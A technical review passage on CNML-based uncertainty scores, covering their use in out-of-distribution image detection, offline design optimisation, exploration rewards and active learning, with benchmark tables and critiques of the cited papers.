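OpenOOD is a public benchmark that supplies trained networks and fixed sets of unfamiliar images. For CIFAR-10, the "near" sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also contain small photographs of objects. The "far" sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Ng and colleagues used the expected self-influence as the score and compared it with the 20 methods then in the benchmark. In 2024, this score ranked first on both MNIST tests (99.40 near, 99.97 far) and both CIFAR-10 tests, and in the middle on CIFAR-100.

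Those rankings are now out of date. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) records the range of each hidden feature over clusters of training images and measures how far a new image falls outside these ranges. It uses the same OpenOOD networks and lists the same results for the older methods, so its numbers are comparable with IF-COMP's, though it doesn't include IF-COMP. *AOE* (2026) trains new networks with the help of outlier images. The AUROCs are:

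| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 88.03 | 90.73 | 80.27 | 77.76 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 90.64 | 92.96 | 80.18 | 82.40 |
| IF-COMP | 92.23 | 95.63 | 79.40 | 79.41 |
| Bounding boxes, best version in each column | 90.76 | 95.15 | 80.26 | 88.65 |
| AOE, joint training | 95.64 | 97.04 | 88.32 | 86.04 |

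Among scores that leave the network unchanged, IF-COMP is still at or near the top on CIFAR-10. One variant of the bounding boxes, which tracks only how often each feature is active, reaches 95.83 on the far sets. On far CIFAR-100 images, IF-COMP is now nine points behind. Changing the training helps more on CIFAR-10, and the outlier images are not the only reason. *AOE* lists T2FNorm, which uses no outlier images and still reaches 96.98 on the far sets.

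IF-COMP also benefited from tuning β on a validation set of OOD images, which OpenOOD provides for this purpose. The bounding-box method didn't use that set. The chosen values of β differ by a factor of 1,000 between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a user without examples of the unfamiliar inputs to expect would have to guess β.

*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) relies on the same geometry. It makes random changes to one layer of a trained network, then refits the next layer by least squares to reproduce that layer's original outputs on training images. Repeating this gives an ensemble whose members agree on familiar inputs and can disagree elsewhere. The bound on how far a member's output can move from the original at a new input grows with that input's leverage, computed from the hidden features. Quint reports that on CIFAR-10 the ensemble predicts well on familiar images and detects unfamiliar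 ones well. An unfamiliar image can still produce little disagreement if the effect of the random changes on it can be predicted from their effect on the training images.

### Language models

No published work appears to have run a CNML estimate on a language model.

The number of labels is one obstacle for language models, which choose each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 entries. At IF-COMP's rate on CIFAR-100, computing one gradient per entry would take about three minutes for a single token, even on a network as small as ResNet-18. Γ is approximately an average over labels drawn from the model's prediction, so a few sampled tokens might be enough to estimate it. Estimating Γ for whole answers is harder because the number of possible texts multiplies with every token, as the number of label sequences does with every label in the original NML.

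The curvature matrix is a smaller obstacle. Grosse and colleagues used the same EKFAC approximation to apply influence functions to large language models in 2023. Kreer and colleagues replace the matrix inversion with random sampling around the trained weights, and report that this works for networks with billions of parameters. But both approaches need training data, which most developers don't release.

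The most similar method used on language models omits the matrix. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) estimates how much the probability of an answer would vary across plausible settings of the weights. To first order, this variance is gᵀCg, where g is the gradient of the probability and C is the covariance of the weights. The paper replaces C with the identity matrix, which leaves the squared length of the gradient.

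The link to CNML is close. If C is G⁻¹/n, the estimate of Γ above is the same as

Γ ≈ Σ_y (variance of p(y|x)) / p(y|x)

For the coin, each label's probability has a variance of 0.016. Dividing each variance by the label's probability and adding the results gives 0.016/0.8 + 0.016/0.2 = 0.1, as before. The gradient-norm score also uses gradients, but it ignores which directions the training data constrain and considers only the answer the model gave.

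Grünefeld and colleagues argue that ignoring the curvature is better than estimating it from the wrong data. They trained a text classifier on 20 newsgroups and ranked test inputs by uncertainty, using curvature from all the data as the reference. Replacing the curvature with the identity matrix gave a rank correlation of 0.979 with the reference. Curvature estimated from a single group of topics gave 0.920 to 0.962 and understated uncertainty most on those topics.

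The score was weak on real questions. Combined with a measure of randomness in the model's output, it predicted whether a language model's answers were correct with an AUROC of 63% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, it was close to chance. These results don't show that a CNML estimate would also fail, because it would account for the alternatives and the curvature, which this score leaves out.

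Two theoretical papers analyze language models in terms of regret. *Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Modern Machine-Learning* (2025) treats next-token prediction as a problem of minimizing regret, and derives a bound that depends mainly on the complexity of the true model and only slightly on the size of the model class. *The Conditional Regret-Capacity Theorem for Batch Universal Prediction* (2025) measures regret on a new batch of text after training on earlier batches. Both compare the prediction with a true source of the data, so neither offers CNML's guarantee for a single input of unknown origin.

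## Scoring inputs with the last layer alone

IF-COMP needs a gradient through the whole network for every label. It takes less compute to freeze every layer except the last and treat that layer as the entire model. The last layer of most classifiers computes a weighted sum of features for each class, as linear regression does, so a formula can replace the refits. Bibas, Feder and Hassner (2021) derived such a formula in *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection* and used the resulting Γ to detect OOD images.

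### Deriving the formula

Let x be the feature vector that the frozen layers produce for an input, and θ_c the last layer's weights for class c. The score of class c is θ_cᵀx. The training fit's probability for class c is p_c = exp(θ_cᵀx)/S, where S is the sum of the exponentials of all the classes' scores.

In linear regression, a refit moves the prediction at x a fraction h/(1 + h) of the way to the new label, where h is the leverage. Bibas and colleagues apply the same update to the score of the proposed class:

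1. If S stayed the same, class c would need a score of log S to have probability one. Its current score is log S + log p_c, which is −log p_c too low.
2. The refit closes a fraction s = h/(1 + h) of this gap. The new score is log S + (1 − s) log p_c, and its exponential is S · p_c^(1−s).
3. The scores of the other classes don't change, so their exponentials still add up to S(1 − p_c). The refitted probability of class c is then p_c^(1−s) / (p_c^(1−s) + 1 − p_c).

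Multiplying the top and bottom of this fraction by p_c^s and adding up the classes gives

Γ = log Σᵢ pᵢ / (pᵢ + pᵢ^s (1 − pᵢ))

The paper writes s as xᵀg, where g is the direction in which the update moves the weights. s is near 0 if x lies along directions that are common among the training features, and it approaches 1 along rare ones. If x has a component in a direction where every training feature has none, s is exactly 1, because changing the weights in that direction can fit the new label without changing the predictions on the training examples.

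The method takes very little computation. One pass through the training set gives the matrix (XᵀX)⁻¹, which is 512 × 512 for a network with 512 features. Each new input then needs one ordinary prediction and one product with this matrix, however many classes there are. The method doesn't need the training data after deployment, and it has no strength parameter like the α of ACNML or IF-COMP.

### A worked example

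Suppose the training fit gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the features are fairly typical, with s = 0.1, the refits give their own labels probabilities of 0.901 and 0.123, which add up to 1.024. Γ is then 0.023, and CNML gives the first class a probability of 0.88. If the features are unusual, with s = 0.9, the refits give 0.908 and 0.469. Γ is then 0.32, and CNML gives the first class only 0.66.

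Almost all of the change comes from the unlikely label. The likely label already has a high probability, so refitting to it changes little.

For small s, the formula is close to a product:

Γ ≈ s · Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(−log pᵢ)

The first factor measures how unusual the features are. The second is similar to the entropy of the network's prediction and is large when that prediction is uncertain. Unless s is close to 1, an input therefore gets a high Γ only if its features are unusual and the prediction is at least somewhat uncertain.

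### Confident predictions and the limit at s = 1

At s = 1, each term of the sum is 1/(2 − pᵢ). Bibas and colleagues give this limit as 1/(2 − pᵢ²) in both the preprint and the published NeurIPS version. This must be a mistake, because Γ rises with s. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, Γ is 0.32 at s = 0.9 and 0.361 at s = 1, but the printed limit would make it 0.295 at s = 1.

The paper also states that Γ is zero whenever the training fit gives one label probability one, whatever the direction of x. This is true for any fixed s below 1, because p^(1−s) goes to zero along with p. At s = 1, p^(1−s) stays at one however small p is, so each label whose probability goes to zero still contributes 1/2 to the sum. The table shows Γ for two classes.

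| Training fit's top probability | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.034 | 0.158 | 0.264 | 0.288 |
| 0.9 | 0.023 | 0.152 | 0.320 | 0.361 |
| 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.079 | 0.322 | 0.401 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0002 | 0.010 | 0.251 | 0.405 |
| 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0000 | 0.00001 | 0.087 | 0.405 |

Reading down the columns, confidence lowers Γ sharply when s is 0.1 or 0.5, but raises it slightly when s is 1.

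This matters when the network is confidently wrong on an OOD input. If it gives the true label a probability of 0.0001, leverage has to reach about 12 before the refit raises that probability to one third. If the probability is 10⁻¹⁰, leverage has to reach about 32. With 512 features and 50,000 training images, the average leverage of a training image is about 0.01.

Leverage can be much higher than that in rare directions. Bibas and colleagues plotted how the training features of several networks vary by direction. For a DenseNet trained on house numbers (the SVHN dataset), about 50 directions held most of the variation, and beyond those the mean square dropped by a factor of roughly 1,000. Suppose 50,000 training examples have feature vectors of length 1, with a mean square of 0.02 in each of 50 strong directions and 0.00002 in each weak one. A new vector of length 1 has a leverage of 0.001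 if it lies in the strong directions. If it lies along a weak one, its leverage is 1 and s is 0.5.

An OOD image along a weak direction then gets Γ = 0.010 if the network is 99.99% confident. This is well above the 0.0003 for a familiar image for which the network gives two classes a probability of 50% each. But if the network gives all the other classes a combined probability of only 10⁻¹⁰ on the OOD image, that image's Γ is 0.00001, which is below the familiar image's. So the score can catch confident errors but can miss the most confident ones.

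### What the shortcuts change

The formula is exact for the update it describes, but that update differs from a real refit of the last layer in several ways.

Networks normally learn by minimizing log-loss, but the update comes from least squares. Bibas and colleagues justify using least squares by restricting the benchmark to a Gaussian model, under which minimizing log-loss is the same as minimizing the squared difference between the correct label's probability and 1. But the update applies least squares to the scores, which generally gives a different solution from applying it to the probabilities.

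Holding S fixed is a second shortcut. Raising one class's score also raises S, so no finite score gives a class a probability of one. This is why the refitted probability is only 1/(2 − p_c) even at s = 1, when the update closes the whole gap, and why Γ stays below its usual maximum of log k. For ten classes, the formula can't give more than log 5.5 = 1.70, compared with log 10 = 2.30. An appendix to the paper plots Γ rising to log k, but only for s above 6, and s never exceeds 1.

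The third shortcut is to scale every feature vector to length 1, so that only its direction affects its leverage. Bibas and colleagues found that OOD images tend to have shorter feature vectors than familiar images do. Leverage grows with the square of the length, so without scaling, halving a vector's length would cut its leverage to a quarter, and many OOD images would look more familiar than they are.

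The one-dimensional logistic regression from earlier shows the combined effect. The training inputs are −2 and −1 for class 0, and 1 and 2 for class 1. The formula requires finite trained weights, so suppose training stopped at a slope of 3, with the boundary at zero. The scaled column uses the same probabilities but computes leverage from features scaled to length 1.

| x | Γ from exact refits | Γ from the formula | Γ from the formula, scaled features |
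|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.06 | below 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.35 | below 0.001 |

Exact CNML gives high uncertainty in the gap and far from the training data. The unscaled formula gives much lower values, but they still rise again far away because s approaches 1 faster than the network's uncertainty approaches zero. With scaling, s levels off at 0.28 while the network becomes increasingly confident, so Γ goes to zero. In a deep network, the feature vector of an unfamiliar image needn't be long, and it can point in a new direction, which an input on a line can't do. But the example shows that scaling can remove the high uncertainty that CNML gives far from the training data.

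As with other restricted refits, the regret guarantee holds only against this benchmark, not against a last layer properly refitted by log-loss, much less a refitted network.

### The 74 benchmarks

Bibas and colleagues tested the score on 74 pairings of a trained network with a set of unfamiliar images. The networks were standard image classifiers (a DenseNet, a WideResNet and several ResNets) trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN or ImageNet. The unfamiliar images included house numbers, scenes from the LSUN and iSUN collections, small ImageNet photographs, and random noise.

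For the DenseNet and the ResNet-34, they added Γ to four existing detectors:

- The baseline uses the highest class probability.
- Gram compares feature correlations inside the network with those of training images from the predicted class.
- Gram compares feature correlations inside the network with those of training images from the predicted class.
- OECC trains the network to give uniform predictions on a set of outlier images.

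The table shows the AUROC before and after adding Γ for networks trained on CIFAR-100.

| Network and unfamiliar images | Baseline | Gram | ODIN | OECC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, house numbers | 82.6 → 96.2 | 97.3 → 98.4 | 92.5 → 96.2 | 97.0 → 97.5 |
| DenseNet, LSUN crops | 80.1 → 93.1 | 91.4 → 94.5 | 91.5 → 93.1 | 93.9 → 96.1 |
| DenseNet, Gaussian noise | 30.6 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 50.6 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
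| ResNet-34, house numbers | 79.3 → 90.9 | 96.0 → 97.9 | 94.0 → 95.4 | 97.0 → 97.6 |
| ResNet-34, LSUN crops | 75.5 → 83.1 | 92.2 → 94.6 | 82.6 → 88.1 | 95.7 → 97.8 |
| ResNet-34, resized ImageNet | 77.1 → 84.4 | 98.9 → 99.2 | 87.7 → 88.5 | 98.7 → 98.9 |

Over all 50 pairings for these two networks, the average gain was 9.9 points over the baseline and 5.5 over ODIN, but only 0.6 over Gram and 0.3 over OECC, both of which already had little room to improve. The largest gain, 69.4 points, was on Gaussian noise, for which the DenseNet's highest class probability had usually been higher than for real test photographs. Adding Γ to OECC lowered the AUROC in one case, from 100 to 99.9, for the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on resized LSUN images.

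The gains over the baseline are still useful because Γ needs no OOD images for tuning, while ODIN and OECC use some. On the LSUN crops, with each score at its best threshold for the DenseNet, Γ also detected 473 OOD images that Gram missed, while Gram detected 76 that Γ missed.

Another 16 pairings used a WideResNet trained with the Energy method, which scores an image by log S and uses outlier images in training. For CIFAR-100, Γ raised the AUROC from 71.4 to 87.0 on resized ImageNet photographs and from 78.4 to 93.6 on iSUN scenes, but lowered it from 95.9 to 95.5 on LSUN crops and from 96.5 to 96.4 on house numbers. For CIFAR-10, no gain exceeded 0.9 points. The paper reports 14 improvements among the 16 pairings, but two of these are ties at the reported precision.

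The last eight pairings used larger photographs, with a 30-class subset of ImageNet as the familiar data. With a ResNet-18, the AUROC rose from 89.99 to 99.79 on CIFAR-10 images but stayed at 92.15 on CIFAR-100 images. The repeated 92.15 may be a copying error, since with a ResNet-101 the AUROC on CIFAR-100 images rose from 93.39 to 99.58.

Results on other measures were more mixed. With a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of familiar images, the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 detects 26% of images of house numbers with the baseline and 79% with Γ. But for the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, adding Γ to ODIN slightly reduced the share of images detected on three sets, for example from 45.4% to 44.1% on iSUN.

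The choice of images also limits what these results show. No network trained on CIFAR-10 was tested on detecting CIFAR-100 images, and none trained on CIFAR-100 was tested on CIFAR-10 images, although OpenOOD includes both near pairings. The networks and image sets differ from OpenOOD's, so the AUROCs aren't directly comparable with IF-COMP's.

### An independent comparison across architectures and training methods

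*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) included the score in a broader test. The results here are from the revised version of the paper, which first appeared in November 2025.

The comparison covered 22 scores on two main architectures: 280 trained copies of VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and 40 copies of a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. The in-distribution datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 regrouped into 20 broader classes, and TinyImageNet. For VGG-13, the training method also varied: ordinary training with a separate confidence predictor, training in which the network can request hints about the label, and training with an option to abstain.

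The unfamiliar images were sorted into near, mid and far groups using distances measured with CLIP, a separate model that represents images and text in the same space. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, for example, the near group was CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the mid group was LSUN, iSUN and house numbers, and the far group was textures and the Places365 scenes.

Their main measure, AUGRC, is the share of inputs that a system wrongly accepts when it accepts only those above a confidence cutoff, averaged over all possible cutoffs, so lower is better. For OOD detection, they compared unfamiliar images only with familiar ones that the network classified correctly. They then ranked the scores in each setting and used statistical tests to find a top group that could not be distinguished from the best score.

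The results for Γ depended strongly on the architecture:

| Distance of the unfamiliar images | Leading scores on VGG-13 | Leading scores on the ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, highest raw class score | mixed, with Γ among them |
| Mid | Energy, similarity to class weights, distance to class boundaries | mainly kernel reconstruction error |
| Far | similarity to class weights, distance to class boundaries, nearest-neighbour guidance | Γ and two scores based on feature residuals |

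On the ViT, Γ was among the top scores for far images when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data. With CIFAR-100, only the two residual-based scores were in the top group for far images. On VGG-13, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier don't name Γ among the leading scores at any distance. This makes the 2021 results look less general, because VGG-13 is convolutional, like all the networks tested then, and the mid-distance images here include house numbers, LSUN and iSUN, which were also used in 2021. Energy, which Γ had beaten by up to 15.6 points on the WideResNet, was among the leading scores on VGG-13.

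Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate such differences to neural collapse, a tendency of well-trained classifiers to map all images of a class to nearly the same feature vector, aligned with that class's weights. The VGG-13 networks were close to this state, but the fine-tuned ViTs were not. They suggest that a ViT keeps feature directions from its earlier training that the fine-tuning images hardly activate but unfamiliar images still can. Both Γ and the residual-based scores are sensitive to such directions, which may explain why they did well together.

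Another of their experiments supports this explanation. Before computing each score, they projected the features onto the directions that held most of the training variation. On VGG-13, this worsened the AUGRC of Γ by 18.3 points on average but changed that of the highest class probability by only 0.07. On the ViT, it worsened Γ by 20.2 points. The projection discards the rare directions, which probably supply most of the information in Γ. A second projection, fitted only to training images of the predicted class, improved Γ by 6.7 points on VGG-13, which put it in two more top groups, but had no significant effect on the ViT.

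Two details make the comparison less decisive. The statistical tests do not correct for the number of pairs compared. With a correction, the average size of the top groups grows from 2.8 scores to 5.0, so a score's absence from a top group is weaker evidence than its presence. The printed definition of Γ also scales the training features to length 1 but not the test features. If the code does the same, Γ would have been at a disadvantage because OOD images have shorter feature vectors.

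No score was best everywhere, so a user has to choose one for a particular network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a simple predictor to shortlist scores using measurements of neural collapse, without OOD images. From VGG-13 to ResNet-18, its shortlists contained a score that performed much closer to the best one than any fixed choice did. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned ViTs, the shortlists were about as good as random ones of the same size. So there is still no reliable way to tell in advance whether Γ will suit a given transformer.

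### A ranking score is not a calibrated prediction

These experiments all test whether Γ ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. They do not test the probabilities that CNML would assign using the same formula, and Bibas and colleagues list calibration as future work.

Γ can rank images well enough to flag unfamiliar ones even when CNML's predictions are almost as confident as the training fit's. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the best threshold for separating familiar images from LSUN crops was a Γ of 0.0024. With natural logarithms, that is a Z of 1.0024, so CNML would lower the top probability of an image at the threshold by at most a quarter of one percent. If the plotted values are fractions of log k, as in one of the paper's other figures, the limit is about one percent.

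For a confident error, the formula reduces the log-loss by roughly the fraction s, as long as s isn't close to 1. If the training fit gives the true label a probability of 0.0001, its log-loss is 9.21. With CNML, the log-loss is 9.12 at s = 0.01 and 4.62 at s = 0.5. Even at s = 0.5, CNML gives the wrong label a probability of 99%.

Γ is also not the probability that an input is unfamiliar. Suppose a system uses the threshold that flags 5% of familiar images and 79% of house numbers, and 100 of its next 10,000 inputs are house numbers. It will flag about 79 house numbers and 495 familiar images, so only 14% of the flagged inputs will be unfamiliar. That may be acceptable if a person reviews each flagged input. A system that acts on the probabilities themselves would need to recalibrate them separately, using data that resemble the unfamiliar inputs it expects.

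## Using CNML when an optimiser seeks out unfamiliar inputs

The experiments so far used fixed sets of test inputs, so overestimating a few inputs caused only a few mistakes. An optimiser searches for inputs with high predicted values, so it will find those overestimates. Suppose 1,000 designs all have a true value of 0, and a model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on the 900 designs that resemble its training data and 1 on the other 100. The highest prediction averages about 0.3 among the familiar designs and 2.5 among the unfamiliar ones, so the search will almost always return an unfamiliar design that is no better than the rest.

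*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in offline optimization, where a program has records of past designs and their measured values but can't test new ones. Staying very close to the recorded designs would avoid the overestimates, but the best designs usually lie at the edge of the data, so the search has to move somewhat away from familiar designs.

### Offline design with one model for each value

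Fu and Levine (2021), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Normalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, use CNML to make such a search more cautious. Their method, NEMO, divides the range of measured values into K bins, usually 20 or 40, and keeps a separate neural network for each bin. Each step of the search has three parts:

1. For each bin, add the current design to a batch of training data with that bin as its label, and update that bin's network by gradient descent.
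2. Record the probability that each network gives its own bin, and normalize as in CNML.
3. Compute the mean of this distribution and change the design slightly in the direction that raises it.

The networks are never fully refitted. The design changes only a little at each search step, so each network starts close to the weights that a full refit would give, and the search step takes roughly K gradient steps.

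Suppose values run from 0 to 1. If every network can fit its own bin at an unfamiliar design, CNML gives a uniform distribution with a mean of about 0.5. A search that maximises this mean, starting from a design with a value of 0.9, would then lower its score by moving there, even if a network fitted only to the training data predicts 0.95.

Fu and Levine tested a different version. Each network computes a single score, which a fixed formula turns into bin probabilities, and the search maximises the plain average of the K scores instead of the CNML mean. This average gives every network equal weight, including those that failed to fit their own bin. It should still be a conservative estimate, because the networks' scores are similar on familiar designs and spread out over the bins on unfamiliar ones.

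Fu and Levine also bound the predicted value. For values between 0 and 1, CNML's mean should be within 2√(Γ/2) of the mean of the model refitted with the true label. This bound is uninformative once Γ reaches 0.5, and with 40 bins, Γ can be as high as 3.69.

Like Fogel and Feder's proof that Γ is never negative, this proof assumes that no other refit gives label y more probability than y's own refit does. If the assumption is false, the bound can fail. For example, suppose two models have training likelihoods in the ratio 1 : 0.15. The first gives labels A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.79 and 0.01, and the second gives them 0.9, 0 and 0.1. Only the refit with C selects the second model, so Z is 1.09 and the bound is 0.42. If A is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, CNML's mean is 0.18 and the mean of the refit with C is 0.9, so the difference of 0.72 exceeds the bound.

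### Results on design problems

Fu and Levine tested NEMO on six tasks from an early version of Design-Bench. On each task they produced 128 designs per run and averaged the results over 16 runs. The table compares NEMO with gradient ascent on a single ordinary network.

| Task | Best design in the data | Best of 128, NEMO | Best of 128, single network | Median, NEMO | Median, single network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
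| Superconductor temperature | 73.9 | 127.0 | 89.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 |
| Protein fluorescence (GFP) | 3.15 | 3.36 | 2.89 | 3.22 | 2.89 |
| Molecule activity | 6.56 | 6.68 | 6.64 | 5.81 | 6.40 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1,362 | 2,130 | 1,051 | 390 | 185 |
| Body of the Ant robot | 108.5 | 393.7 | 399.9 | 326.9 | 318.0 |
| Body of the D'Kitty robot | 215.9 | 431.6 | 390.7 | 180.8 | 255.3 |

NEMO's best design beat the single network's on five tasks, by a wide margin on superconductors and the hopping robot. Its median design was worse than the single network's on two tasks, so it did not reliably keep the whole batch away from bad designs. On the hopping robot, an ensemble of ordinary networks reached 1,877, and the runs varied so much that NEMO's lead over the ensemble is only about 1.2 standard errors. Fu and Levine write that NEMO had the highest median on superconductors, but their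 table gives 72.4 for Bayesian optimization with a Gaussian process and 66.4 for NEMO.

The scores for superconductors, proteins and molecules come from another learned model, because nobody made the designs. A search could exploit that model's errors too. Fu and Levine also used a grid search to choose the learning rates that gave the highest performance. If they measured performance with the true scores, they used information that a real offline designer doesn't have, and Design-Bench's rules forbid such tuning.

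### Simpler rivals for offline design

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, try to prevent overestimates with one network instead of K. During training, their method (COMs) runs 50 steps of gradient ascent from recorded designs to reach the designs a search would find. It then adds a penalty that lowers the network's predictions on those designs and raises them on the recorded ones. COMs did best on four of seven tasks and beat the best earlier method by a factor of 1.16 overall.

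Even this much caution doesn't always help. *ROMO* (2023) compared methods on modified versions of two Design-Bench tasks, and plain gradient ascent scored higher than COMs on both. On a DNA-binding task, gradient ascent's best designs scored 0.990 and COMs' scored 0.984, while the average designs scored 0.647 and 0.607 respectively. On the hopping robot, the best designs scored 1,443 for gradient ascent and 1,139 for COMs, but with standard deviations of 947 and 712.

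The comparison in *ROMO* shows that a cautious method can lose to a naive search on tasks of this kind, but it doesn't include NEMO, so it doesn't show whether K networks are worth the extra computation. Trabucco and colleagues left the protein task out of the published Design-Bench because it didn't distinguish between the methods, which makes one of NEMO's clearer wins over the single network less convincing.

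### CNML as a reward for exploration

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Writing a good reward function is often difficult, so some methods instead use examples of successful states that the user provides, such as a door being open. A classifier learns to separate these examples from the states the agent has visited, and the probability of success it assigns to a state becomes the reward.

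An ordinary classifier can put a sharp boundary anywhere between the two groups. The reward is then close to zero wherever the agent has been, so it gives the agent no direction. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) instead uses CNML's probability of success as the reward. An unvisited state between the two groups can take either label, like the point in the gap between the blue and orange dots, so its reward is about one half.

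The rule is simplest when the classifier has a separate parameter for each state, so that nothing learned about one state affects another. Each state is then like a separate coin, and CNML gives Laplace's rule, (successes + 1)/(visits + 2). If a state appears G times among the success examples and the agent has visited it N times, with each visit counted as a failure, the rule becomes

q(success) = (G + 1)/(N + G + 2)

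Here "visits" means all N + G records of the state. Li and colleagues write the theorem in the longer form because their N counts only the agent's own visits. For a state with no success examples, the reward is 1/(N + 2).

| Success examples (G) | Agent's visits (N) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 8 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 98 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.10 |

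The agent therefore seeks out rarely visited states and has less incentive to return as its visits accumulate. The last row shows that visits to a genuine goal also count as failures, which can push the goal's reward below that of an unvisited state. MURAL limits this problem by training the classifier on equal numbers of success examples and visited states. If there is a single goal state and the agent spends all its time there, the reward stays at one half.

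### Learning to refit in one step

The agent needs a reward for thousands of states, and the classifier changes as it explores. MURAL makes the refits fast with meta-learning, which trains a network's starting weights so that it can adapt quickly to a new task. Here each task is one CNML refit:

1. Take states from the data and give each of them both possible labels.
2. For each state and label, take one gradient step from the starting weights on the data plus that example, and measure the loss afterwards.
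3. Adjust the starting weights to make this later loss as small as possible.

For a new state, MURAL takes one gradient step for each possible label and combines the results as in CNML. Unlike ACNML, it still uses the training data in each refit, but it learns initial weights from which one step is enough.

MURAL makes two changes to keep the new example from having too little effect on training. With 2,048 examples in batches of 32, only one batch in 64 would contain the new example, so MURAL includes it in every batch and reduces its weight proportionally, which leaves the total objective unchanged. MURAL also reduces the weight of training examples as their distance from the new state grows, to 10% at a chosen distance and 1% at twice that distance.

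The second change does alter the objective. A state far from all the others has almost no examples to contradict either label, so its reward moves towards one half. Exact CNML doesn't always have this effect, as the barrier model showed, so MURAL favours distant states partly because of a distance that Li and colleagues tuned for each task.

Computing one reward takes about 0.009 seconds, compared with 15 to 21 seconds for a full refit and 0.0004 seconds for an ordinary classifier. In the mazes, a round of training with 1,000 new samples takes 39 seconds. Li and colleagues estimate that the same round would take more than four hours with full refits.

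### Results in mazes and on simulated robots

Li and colleagues tested MURAL in simulation on two mazes, three robot-arm tasks, a four-legged robot and a robotic hand, using 150 success examples for each task. They report that it outperformed the earlier methods on all seven tasks, with five runs per task. The earlier methods included VICE, which uses an ordinary success classifier, and VICE with an added bonus for novelty. MURAL also did about as well as or better than a hand-written reward based on straight-line distance to the goal.

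Other tests isolated parts of the method. MURAL did much worse with a single gradient step and no meta-learning. Using CNML only as a novelty bonus, with no success examples in its data, alongside an ordinary success classifier also did much worse, so the gain didn't come from counting visits alone. Li and colleagues also scrambled a maze's coordinates so that neighbouring states no longer looked similar. MURAL still solved the maze in most runs, as expected from the count formula, but it did better in the original maze.

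*Outcome-directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation* (2023) uses the meta-learned CNML classifier to choose practice goals for an agent. This shows that the classifier is useful beyond its original setting, but not that it works better than a simpler measure of uncertainty.

### Why uncertainty discourages one search and encourages the other

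In both systems, CNML moves uncertain predictions towards the middle of the range. The middle is lower than the values of the best recorded designs, where NEMO starts, but higher than the near-zero rewards of the states where MURAL's agent starts, which it has visited without success.

Each direction suits its problem because only the agent gets feedback. If an unfamiliar state turns out to be useless, the visit enters the data as a failure and the reward falls from 1/2 to 1/3. An offline designer can't correct an overestimate this way. Trabucco and colleagues argue more generally that optimism about untested designs helps a search only if it can test them.

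Maximizing CNML's mean is therefore not cautious in every offline search. If NEMO started from designs worth 0.2, an unfamiliar design with a uniform prediction between 0 and 1 would look better than all of them, because its mean is 0.5. In one experiment, Fu and Levine started from the worst designs, and the median design improved much less when they turned the CNML updates off. Some of CNML's benefit in that experiment may have come from drawing the search toward unfamiliar designs, not from caution. A designer who wants caution from any starting point could maximize a low percentile of the CNML distribution instead of its mean. For the same uniform prediction, the 10th percentile is 0.1.

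### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning is another kind of search, in which a program decides which examples a person should label. If the pool contains irrelevant images, they may well have the highest Γ, so a program that chooses by highest Γ may select them. Shayovitz and Feder's *Active Learning for Individual Data via Minimal Stochastic Complexity* instead proposes choosing the candidate whose label would most help on a sample of unlabelled test inputs. For each candidate, the method assumes the label that would leave the largest total regret on those inputs, then chooses the candidate for which this worst case is smallest.

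Suppose a sharp barrier lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8, and the test inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Every candidate in that gap has the same Γ, log 2, so Γ alone can't rank them. Labelling an input at 0.7 could leave a gap of 0.5, while labelling one at 0.5 leaves a gap of 0.3 whichever label comes back. The criterion selects the midpoint each time, and Shayovitz and Feder prove that it reduces to binary search in this model class.

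For deep networks, the criterion would need a refit for every combination of candidate, test input and labels. In *Deep Individual Active Learning*, Shayovitz, Bibas and Feder (2024) replace the refits with 100 random versions of one network, made by dropout. For each combination, their method (DIAL) picks the version that best fits both labels. They tested it on pools that included unfamiliar images. Choosing one of these used up a label request but added nothing to the training set. The table gives the number of requests each method needed to reach a given accuracy. BALD requests the labels that reveal most about the network's weights, EPIG requests those that reveal most about its predictions on test inputs, and Core-set chooses examples that cover the pool.

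| Data and accuracy | DIAL | BALD | EPIG | Core-set | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 85% | 73 | 83 | 84 | 117 | 145 |
| EMNIST characters, 25% | 59 | 59 | 59 | 62 | 80 |
| EMNIST characters, 40% | 138 | 154 | 157 | 221 | 281 |
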